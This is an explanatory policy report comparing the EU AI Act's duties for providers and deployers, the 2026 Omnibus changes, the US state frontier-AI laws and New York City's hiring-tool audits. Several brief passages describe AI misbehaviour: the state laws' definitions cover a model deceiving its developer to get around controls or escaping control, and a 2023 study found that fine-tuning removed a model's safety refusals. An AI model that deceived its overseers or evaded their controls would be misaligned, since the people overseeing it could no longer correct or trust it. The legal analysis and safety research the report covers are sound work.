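The Act also covers only AI. Its definition generally leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so a town could replace a trained model with a hand-written points list and have no duties under the Act. Canada's federal directive would cover both kinds of system.

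### What providers and deployers each have to do

The Act uses the method of EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a product is safe before selling it. The provider of an AI system takes the manufacturer's role, while the deployer has a shorter list of duties, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The table compares the main duties.

| | Provider | Deployer |
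|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, complete a conformity assessment and register the system | Assign trained staff with the authority to oversee it; employers must also inform workers |
| Data | Check the quality of training and testing data, including for bias | Make sure input data is relevant and representative, if the deployer controls it |
| Documents | Write technical documentation and instructions for use | Follow the instructions and keep automatic logs for at least six months |
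| During use | Monitor the system on the market, correct faults and report serious incidents | Monitor the system; suspend it and alert others if it may be dangerous; report serious incidents |
| People affected | Design the system so that a human can oversee it | Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them |

A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Providers assess their own products for almost everything in Annex III, where outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems such as facial recognition. A company that sells fraud scores can therefore assess its own software, sign a declaration and start selling.

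The provider also has considerable discretion over what counts as safe enough. Gill-Pedro points out that its risk measures must be "appropriate" and the remaining risk "acceptable", which are vague terms. Technical standards are supposed to make these terms more precise, but private standard-setting bodies write the standards, and large companies have disproportionate influence in those bodies.

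Some cities will have the duties of both a provider and a deployer. Amsterdam designed Smart Check itself and ran it on real applications, which would probably make the city a provider under the Act. A town that configures a general-purpose chatbot to rank benefit applications might also become a provider, because it would be giving the model a new, high-risk purpose. A small town could easily take on a provider's duties this way without noticing.

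The Act's duties for deployers would have helped a welfare recipient in Rotterdam. She would have known that a high-risk system was involved. She could have asked for an explanation of a decision that significantly affected her and complained to the national authority, according to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. But deployers have to keep logs for only six months, unless another law requires longer. If the city flagged her in January and demanded a repayment in September, it might already have deleted the record of her score.

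Police have extra duties when they use AI to identify a suspect from recorded images. They must request authorisation from a court or a similar authority within 48 hours, document each use and report on their searches every year. They do not need authorisation for a first identification based on objective facts linked to the crime, and this exemption might well cover West Fargo's search for the woman with the fake ID. But police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match, so an arrest like Angela Lipps's would need further evidence.

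### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 adds a duty that applies mainly to the public sector. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The same duty applies to any company that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt.

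The European Parliament wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to do this assessment, but negotiations with the member states narrowed the duty, as Gill-Pedro recounts. As a result, a town hall that uses AI to rank job applicants must do the assessment, but an ordinary company using the same software does not have to.

According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment has six parts. A town with a fraud score would have to describe:

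1. how the score fits into its work, such as which staff see it and what they do next;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. which groups the system is likely to affect, such as single parents or people who speak the language poorly;
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the vendor has disclosed;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what it will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how residents can complain.

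In similar cases the town may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This saves work, but if fifty towns reuse the provider's text, perhaps none of them will have thought about its own residents. A town must update its assessment when it considers that something has changed.

The town then sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve or respond to the assessment, and the town does not have to wait before switching the system on. If the assessment leads the authority to suspect that the system threatens people's rights, it can investigate, order corrections and have the system withdrawn. But the Act does not require it to look for problems in every assessment it receives. Alberta's privacy commissioner could not make Edmonton's police wait for her review either,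 but she does send comments when she has finished.

None of the six parts requires a test. A town could describe the risk of bias against migrants without measuring it, and complete the whole form without comparing its scores with a random sample. By contrast, the White House memo M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test high-impact systems before deployment. The 2026 amendments give towns that want to check for bias a clearer legal basis by allowing, but not requiring, deployers to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin under strict conditions.

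*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble suggests that deployers "could" involve representatives of the people affected, but the Act doesn't require this. Article 27 would therefore have given Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose objections the city largely overrode, no right to be consulted.

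The Act requires the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, to produce a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, with an automated tool. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* presents a draft. Deployers may also refer to an earlier data protection assessment instead of repeating it. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority released free software that scores four risk indicators for each right affected. Such software may help a town without a lawyer, but it cannot measure how often the AI system is wrong.

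### What the EU changed in July 2026

The amendments are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers separated it from a larger package of digital laws to meet that deadline.

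According to the Omnibus, the delay was mainly because the technical standards and guidance were late and the national authorities were set up late. The Commission had proposed linking the new date to the arrival of standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

The Omnibus also softened a general duty on staff training. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them learn. Under a separate duty, deployers must still assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems.

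The most important change for towns, though, may be to the transition rule in Article 111, which exempts systems already on the market before the start date from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording together. The start date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so systems that reach the market in the 16 months between those dates also qualify for the exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline the Omnibus left unchanged.

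According to a recital, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a particular model went on the market, so a town that buys an unchanged copy years later still appears to benefit.

### A town buys a fraud score

Suppose a town buys a trained model that scores welfare recipients, and that the model counts as high-risk. The dates on which the duties begin depend more on the vendor's sales history than on anything the town does:

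| Vendor first sells the model | Town starts using it | Duties begin under the original Act | Duties begin now |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2030 |
| October 2027 | January 2029 | January 2029 | August 2030 |
| February 2028 | June 2028 | June 2028 | June 2028 |
| October 2026, with a major redesign in March 2028 | January 2027 | January 2027 | March 2028 |

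In the first case, a 16-month postponement gives the town an exemption of about three years and seven months. Rotterdam used its model for around four years, so a city could adopt a similar system, use it for almost as long and drop it before the Act required an assessment.

In the third case, the vendor must complete its conformity assessment and register the model before selling it. The town must carry out its own assessment, notify the authority and register its use before June 2028. Once the town starts scoring people, it must tell them it is doing so.

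The second case rests on a less certain reading of the law. A town starting in 2029 would have a good argument that it is exempt, because Article 111 exempts "operators", a term that includes deployers. But the recital mainly discusses providers, and a court might decide that the town should assess its use first.

The fourth case also gives vendors a reason not to fix flawed models. If a vendor discovers that its model wrongly flags too many single mothers, a thorough redesign may trigger all the Act's duties at once, while leaving the model alone preserves the exemption until 2030. Small corrections may not count as significant changes, but it is unclear how much retraining would.

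The Act treats private employers more leniently than towns, because the 2030 deadline applies only to systems intended for public authorities. If a company uses hiring software that first went on sale before December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, the company may never have to meet the Act's high-risk duties for it. Hiring software tends to change often, which limits this advantage. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that member states can also pass laws that protect workers better than the Act does.

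Towns and companies must obey data protection and equality law throughout.

### Who has to register

Public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database before they start, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page. They must also check that the provider has registered the system, and may not use it if the provider has not. This check is a useful safeguard because a town clerk can search a database much more easily than she can evaluate a model.

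The database will be public and searchable, under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 71* page. A town's entry must include a summary of its fundamental rights assessment. A reporter could therefore find towns that score welfare recipients without sending the hundred information requests that Lighthouse Reports sent.

Several kinds of deployer will be missing from the public list. Police, migration, asylum and border authorities register in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, and their entries omit the summary. Critical infrastructure systems go on national lists. Private deployers may register but generally do not have to, so the database will usually show which hiring products are for sale but not which companies use them.

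A public description of a surveillance system might help suspects avoid it, which is a decent reason to keep some police entries closed. It is harder to justify keeping residents from knowing that their local police use facial recognition at all. The problem in New Orleans was that the police had not told the city council about the live matches, and under the Act a local council could not look them up either.

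The dates in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* show that the EU kept the registration rules on their original schedule. But it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a town probably has nothing to register before December 2027.

### Fines and national authorities

A company that breaks the deployer rules in Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far such fines apply to public bodies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A town in one country could therefore face a large fine for a breach that carries no fine for a town in a neighbouring country. The EU's data protection law gives governments a similar choice, and Germany and Austria generally do not fine their public authorities under it.

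Exempting towns from fines can be sensible, because a fine moves taxpayers' money from the town to another part of the state and may leave the residents whom the system harmed with fewer services. An authority can still order the town to fix the system or stop using it. But the EU did not accept this argument for its own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 100*.

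The rules are weaker still for the fundamental rights assessment. The €15 million fine applies to breaches of the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not to breaches of the assessment duty under Article 27. Member states must lay down penalties for other breaches, so a town that skips the assessment may still be penalised, but the size and form of the penalty depend on national law.

The national authorities may be a bigger problem than the fines. The rules requiring member states to designate them have applied since August 2025, yet nearly a year later the Omnibus cited their "delayed establishment" as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties. The authorities have until December 2027 to hire staff and learn how to examine a scoring model. France alone has about 35,000 municipalities, and authorities will also have to watch employers, banks, schools and the companies that sell to them.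 They will probably have to rely on complaints and on assessments that happen to catch someone's attention.

Delays at a market surveillance authority could also hold up other oversight bodies. Under the Omnibus, an equality body that wants documents created under the Act asks the authority, which can obtain them from the town. Equality bodies can still ask the town directly if other laws give them that power, but the rest depend on the authority to respond promptly.

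### The AI Office and the makers of general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules and a central supervisor, the AI Office, which oversees the companies that make them whichever EU country they sell in. These companies must document their models, and makers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce serious risks. The rules have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Makers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

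The Omnibus gave the AI Office a second job. It now also supervises many of the AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It can:

- demand information and access to a system;
- enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms;
- appoint outside experts and auditors;
- charge the company for the cost of an investigation that finds a breach;
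- impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates.

National authorities have many of the same investigative powers, so the legal difference is smaller than this list suggests, and smaller than the difference in focus. The AI Office oversees a few very prominent companies, and the Omnibus requires the EU to give it adequate resources, though only within the normal budget process. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while the high-risk duties for towns were still a year away. Some American states have also started with duties for frontier developers.

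The AI Office's new role does not include supervising towns that use AI. If OpenAI sold a town a benefits assistant built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and the national authority would supervise the town. If a small local firm built the assistant on OpenAI's model instead, the national authority would supervise both the firm and the town, and the AI Office would be responsible only for the model. If that assistant treated applicants unfairly, investigators might need to examine the model, the firm's changes and the town's instructions to its staff, but no single supervisor would have authority over all three.

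### Whether most duties should fall on the provider

The argument for placing most of the duties on providers is quite strong. The vendor of a fraud score chose the training data and the variables, and can correct a fault for all its customers at once. A town with two people in its benefits office lacks both the access and the expertise to do this. Ontario tested AI scribes centrally for much the same reason.

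The Act makes more allowance for small companies than for small towns. Small firms get simplified documents and lower fines, and the Omnibus extended some of this relief to mid-sized firms with fewer than 750 employees. The Commission must consider local authorities' needs when it writes guidelines, but Article 27 requires a village to complete the same assessment as a ministry. A lighter version for very small bodies might be reasonable, particularly if they use a product that another authority has already assessed properly.

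The late standards are a good reason to delay the providers' duties, because a vendor cannot easily build to a standard that does not exist. They are a weaker reason to delay the deployers' duties because, as Gill-Pedro notes, the standards concern only providers' obligations. A town can tell residents that software is scoring them, and name the officer who can overrule a score, without a standard. It needs information from the vendor to do a good assessment, and might not get that information until the vendor's duties start, but it could do much of the work beforehand.

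The main weakness of relying on providers is that they do not control how customers use their products. Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar whom Gill-Pedro cites, argues that how deployers use and adapt a system can matter as much as its original design. In a town, its use includes which score triggers an investigation, what investigators do at someone's door, and whether officials treat a high score as a reason to look further or as proof.

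Even an accurate account of the model can mislead a town whose residents differ from those in the vendor's test. Suppose a vendor correctly reports that its model flags 70% of people who have broken a rule and 20% of those who have not. The vendor's test city has 1,000 recipients, 200 of whom have broken a rule. In the town, only 50 out of 1,000 have:

- in the test city, the model flags 140 people correctly and 160 wrongly, so just over half of those flagged are innocent;
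- in the town, it flags 35 people correctly and 190 wrongly, so about five in six are innocent.

The model works as described in both places, and the vendor has hidden nothing. But only the town can find out how rare violations are among its recipients, by investigating a random sample of them. Article 26 requires the town to monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions, which might not include such a check.

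Member states could probably require more than the Act does. Gill-Pedro argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, whereas the rules for providers also set a maximum. In his view, a public body may carry out a deeper assessment, assess a system that is not high-risk, or decide not to use a system at all. His example is a local authority that worries an AI spam filter might discard emails from suicidal residents. The Act does not require the authority to assess the filter, but it could do so anyway.

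Gill-Pedro's argument depends on an analogy with trade law. The EU's top court has allowed countries to regulate how shops sell goods, such as their opening hours, as long as the rules treat imported and domestic goods alike. He thinks a public body's decision about whether and how to use AI is similar. One of the Act's recitals seems to contradict this, because it states that countries may not restrict the use of AI unless the Act allows it. Coordinated refusals by public bodies might also count as a trade barrier. If he is right, a national parliament could require its towns to test every fraud score on a random sample of residents before using it, and would not have to wait until 2030.

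## State laws on frontier developers and the businesses that build on their models

The EU AI Act imposes duties on both the companies that build AI and the organisations that use it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover only the handful of developers that train the most powerful models. An ordinary business that builds a product on one of those models has almost no duties under these state laws, even if its product can hurt somebody.

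### Who counts as a frontier developer

The three laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Whoever trains one is a frontier developer, and is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the serious duties apply only to large frontier developers.

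California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It followed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group to design an alternative (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

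New York's RAISE Act originally had different thresholds. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* describes a version that covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. That version also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from a larger one's outputs. An amendment signed in March 2026 aligned New York's rules with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no clause on distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

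The threshold is practical because a developer can estimate computing power before training a model, but computing power is a crude measure of danger. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and whoever trained it then would be far below the threshold. In the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions.

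Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell yet could train a frontier model without counting as a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a basic report about the model and tell the state about serious incidents. But the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not use them against a start-up that did neither.

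### What the developers must do

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

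Frontier developers choose their own risk thresholds and safeguards. The state can penalise them for breaking their promises, but the laws set no safety standard that a model must meet. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey says regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries after somebody steals a model or the developer loses control of it, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

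| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
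| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The details below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text that preceded the signed law. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit tests whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means whether it has followed its own framework, so a developer whose framework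 promises little could pass.

Moses reports that California has created a voluntary scheme for approved auditors, and that in September 2026 Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on making independent verification compulsory.

New York and Illinois charge large frontier developers for the cost of supervising them, so each state's supervising office does not have to compete with roads and schools for its budget. Few overseers of small deployers have solved this funding problem. Both states will also publish a list of the large frontier developers, which should be easy to compile because most of them will already be well known.

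Incident reports stay secret in all three states. The public gets a yearly summary without names, and California must produce its first one in January 2027.

The laws also limit what cities can regulate. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Illinois text lets only the state regulate frontier models. Neither clause seems aimed at a city's decision about which AI tools its police may use.

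### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress could replace these state laws with a national one, a step lawyers call preemption. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, proposed a statement that federal rules may implicitly override conflicting state laws.

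None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) stresses. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel state laws. A court might disagree, but until one does, or Congress acts, companies must treat the state laws as binding.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the bill could displace all three state frontier laws. A frontier developer's plan from the same week would write those three laws into federal law and then bar states from going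 further, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and the House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, all of which the state laws require. The federal replacement would be tougher in some ways. Licensed outside bodies would continually assess the largest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the summary on BillTrack50. Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

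The bill would leave states free to regulate deployers and users, protect minors and enforce general law. In November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would keep stricter state laws in force. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), so a new version will probably be more favorable to strict state laws.

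### A counselling app on an open model

Suppose a company with eight employees wants to sell a counselling app. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone copy and change its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model has 70 billion parameters. The company fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on 10,000 counselling transcripts of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each.

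A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 70 billion × 20 million = 8.4 × 10¹⁸

That is about one 12-millionth of the threshold. The same rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the original training run, around a sixteenth of the threshold, if the model's developer used 15 trillion tokens. In that case nobody in the chain is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a framework, report an incident or hire an auditor.

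The answer is less obvious if the original model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. All three laws count the original training run toward a modified model's total, so the app's version could be a frontier model too. California and New York then count only the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which should exclude the small company. The Illinois text lacks those words, and a very strict reading might include the company, though it is hard to believe that legislators intended this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's law excludes companies that only use or host other developers' models or build applications on them.

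If the strict reading won, little would change. The company would have to publish facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. About the worst thing a counselling app could do is tell a suicidal user that her family would be better off without her. Even if she then killed herself, this would not normally be a critical safety incident, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe and nobody would have lost control of the model. If the app harmed 200 people in separate conversations over a year, those harms would probably not count as a "single incident".

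So a lower threshold would not bring this harm under the frontier laws. A company with Google's revenue could run the same app and would not have to report the death to the state. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts New York's law with most state AI laws, which cover issues such as bias and consumer deception.

### The laws that still apply to the app

Each of the three laws states that it adds to existing duties without replacing any, so the counselling company must still obey many existing laws.

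The FTC can act if the company misleads its customers, such as by advertising the app as clinically proven without having tested it. State attorneys general have similar powers, and New York expanded its attorney general's powers in 2026, according to New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026). In New York, a practice can be unfair even without a false claim if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8811*. An app that handles suicidal users badly might well meet that test.

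An injured user or her family could also sue. Product liability law holds makers responsible for defective designs and missing warnings, though courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with product liability claims over her son's suicide against Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions. The ruling did not decide fault, and a family still has to prove that the app's design caused the harm.

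Privacy law only partly protects the transcripts. The main federal health privacy law covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but usually not an app that people download for themselves. The FTC has filled part of this gap. In 2023 it made the online counselling company BetterHelp pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' sensitive data with advertisers after promising to keep it private.

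Some states have gone further for this kind of product. ZwillGen (2025) noted a growing number of state proposals on companion chatbots and mental health treatment. In August 2025, eleven months before it passed SB 315, Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Also in 2025, California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Whether either law covers the app depends on how it works and what the company calls it. If the company calls it "wellness coaching", the app may fall outside a ban on therapy even if users treat it as a therapist.

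A small company is thus subject to many laws, but most are enforced only after somebody is hurt and complains. People who confide in a counselling app may be especially reluctant to complain, since a lawsuit could make their conversations public. A user who gets subtly bad advice for months may blame herself rather than the app.

### The case for starting with the largest developers

The case for regulating only a few developers starts with the harms that worry lawmakers most, such as AI helping somebody build a biological weapon. If any AI system can do this, one of the most capable models will probably be able to do it first. Obernolte makes this case for his bill in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, saying it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". California's legislature likewise wanted to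 avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan developed the theory in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They compare laws triggered by how someone uses AI, by the properties of a particular model, and by the kind of company that develops it. They think rules about use can burden many ordinary businesses while missing dangers that arise inside a laboratory before anyone outside has used the model. Thresholds for individual models go out of date quickly as training methods change. They therefore favour rules for the company as a whole, triggered by something like its annual spending on AI research and development. Such rules could cover its security, its internal use of unreleased models and how its managers make decisions about risk.

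The state laws combine a model threshold with a company revenue threshold. A spending test seems better than the revenue test because it would have covered a start-up with billions from investors and no revenue.

Supervision is also much easier when there are few companies. Ten specialists could get to know five developers well but could do little to supervise 50,000 businesses that use the developers' models. The developers can afford to comply, and they have the experts who understand the system. If 10,000 businesses rent a model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer can also correct a dangerous behaviour in all their products overnight with a single change.

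These are good arguments for having frontier laws but weaker ones for having only those laws, because they assume either that the worst harms are catastrophic or that whatever the developer makes safe will stay safe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### What happens to a model downstream

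Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a customer who fine-tunes a model can undo this training, sometimes by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with many harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less.

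The accidental kind is the more likely problem for the counselling app. Transcripts of warm, patient counsellors might teach the model never to contradict anyone, including a user who says she has stopped taking her medication because she feels fine. The experiment is three years old and developers' defences have improved since, so the app might not have this problem. To find out, the company would have to test the app before and after fine-tuning, which no frontier law requires.

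Corrections do not reach an open-weight model automatically either. If the original developer releases a version that fixes a flaw, the counselling company has to download it, repeat its fine-tuning and test the result, which a company with eight employees may put off for a year.

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung point out that businesses which modify a model can make it more capable or weaken its safety features, and so defeat rules aimed at the original developer. They write that governments could regulate these businesses directly, but the businesses are numerous and varied, and burdensome requirements could discourage useful work. Governments could instead make the original developer limit the risk, for example by restricting what customers may change. They could also clarify how liability law applies to modified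 models, or publish voluntary guidance.

Williams and her colleagues expect duties on the original developers to be necessary, and would add duties for downstream businesses that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This seems sensible for weapons and cyberattacks, but it would do less to prevent the counselling app's harms, which depend on who is using it. A blunt answer about a drug's side effects may help a nurse but frighten an anxious teenager. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know which of them will read it, while the company that sells the app at least knows it is selling to people in distress.

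### Developers as overseers of their customers

Frontier developers already act as private regulators of the businesses that rent their models, because they set usage policies and can suspend customers who break them. Some of these policies are stricter than any of the three state laws. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review AI advice on therapy or mental health before it reached a consumer. If the counselling company had rented Anthropic's model instead of downloading an open one, that rule could have affected its business far more than SB 53.

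A case involving an AI teddy bear in November 2025 shows what such policies can achieve. The bear, Kumma, came from FoloToy, a company in Singapore, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers at the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested it and other AI toys for the report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Kumma told them where to find knives, pills and matches and described how to light a match. In longer conversations, it also discussed sexual topics in detail.

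Within days of the group publishing its findings on 13 November, FoloToy stopped selling the bear and promised a safety review, and OpenAI suspended the company's access for breaking its policies, which prohibit uses that endanger or sexualise minors. Alberta's privacy commissioner could not have stopped Edmonton's police nearly as fast.

But OpenAI acted publicly only after outsiders had reported the problem. The bear was already on sale, and the testers needed no special access to find the problem, only the toy and some time. OpenAI could have tested it too. A developer with a very large number of customers cannot test every product, but it could start with those meant for children. A developer also has a financial interest in keeping its customers, and it can change its own policies at any time.

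The suspension was short. About a week after withdrawing the bear, FoloToy put it back on sale, saying it had tested the toy and strengthened its safeguards. Before the end of the month, the news site Futurism reported that Kumma's owners could again choose OpenAI models. The new version may well have been much safer, but parents mostly had to rely on the company's word. A public regulator that lifted a ban would normally have to explain why.

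SB 53 was not yet in force, but even if it had been, OpenAI would not have had to tell California about the bear's statements or the suspension, because the statements were not a critical safety incident. With little added burden, a state could require large developers to report how many customers they suspend, why, and on what conditions they reinstate them. Consumer authorities would then learn about products like Kumma without waiting for a charity to buy one.

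Such a rule would still miss products that run on open-weight models. These models' licences often forbid harmful uses too, but the developer cannot monitor or shut off a copy that a customer runs on its own computer. If FoloToy had built Kumma on an open-weight model, retailers and consumer protection agencies would have had to act in OpenAI's place, and the bears already sold would have kept working.

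## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

The frontier laws require nothing of a company that uses AI to decide whom to interview, but New York City's Local Law 144 covers this use. The city council passed it in late 2021, and it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its duties fall on the employer, not the vendor that built the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which mostly deals with consumer scams and workplace rules such as sick leave, began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

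### What an employer has to do

The law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods to "substantially" assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guide for employers, the law covers screening out applicants even if a person makes the final choice. It does not cover searching a résumé bank for people to invite, because those people have not applied. The job must belong to an office in the city, though it can be remote. The law sets no minimum employer size, so a shop with five employees has the same duties as a bank.

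An employer that uses such a tool must:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias every year;
- publish a summary of the latest audit, including the number of applicants and the results for each group;
- tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

An employer can meet the notice requirement by posting a general notice on its jobs page. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, for example because of a disability. An applicant without such a legal ground cannot insist that a person assess her instead, although some law firms describe this provision as a right to opt out.

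### How to calculate an impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest rate. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 80 of the men and 45 of the women on to an interview:

- selection rate for men: 80 ÷ 200 = 40%
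- selection rate for women: 45 ÷ 150 = 30%
- impact ratio for women: 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75

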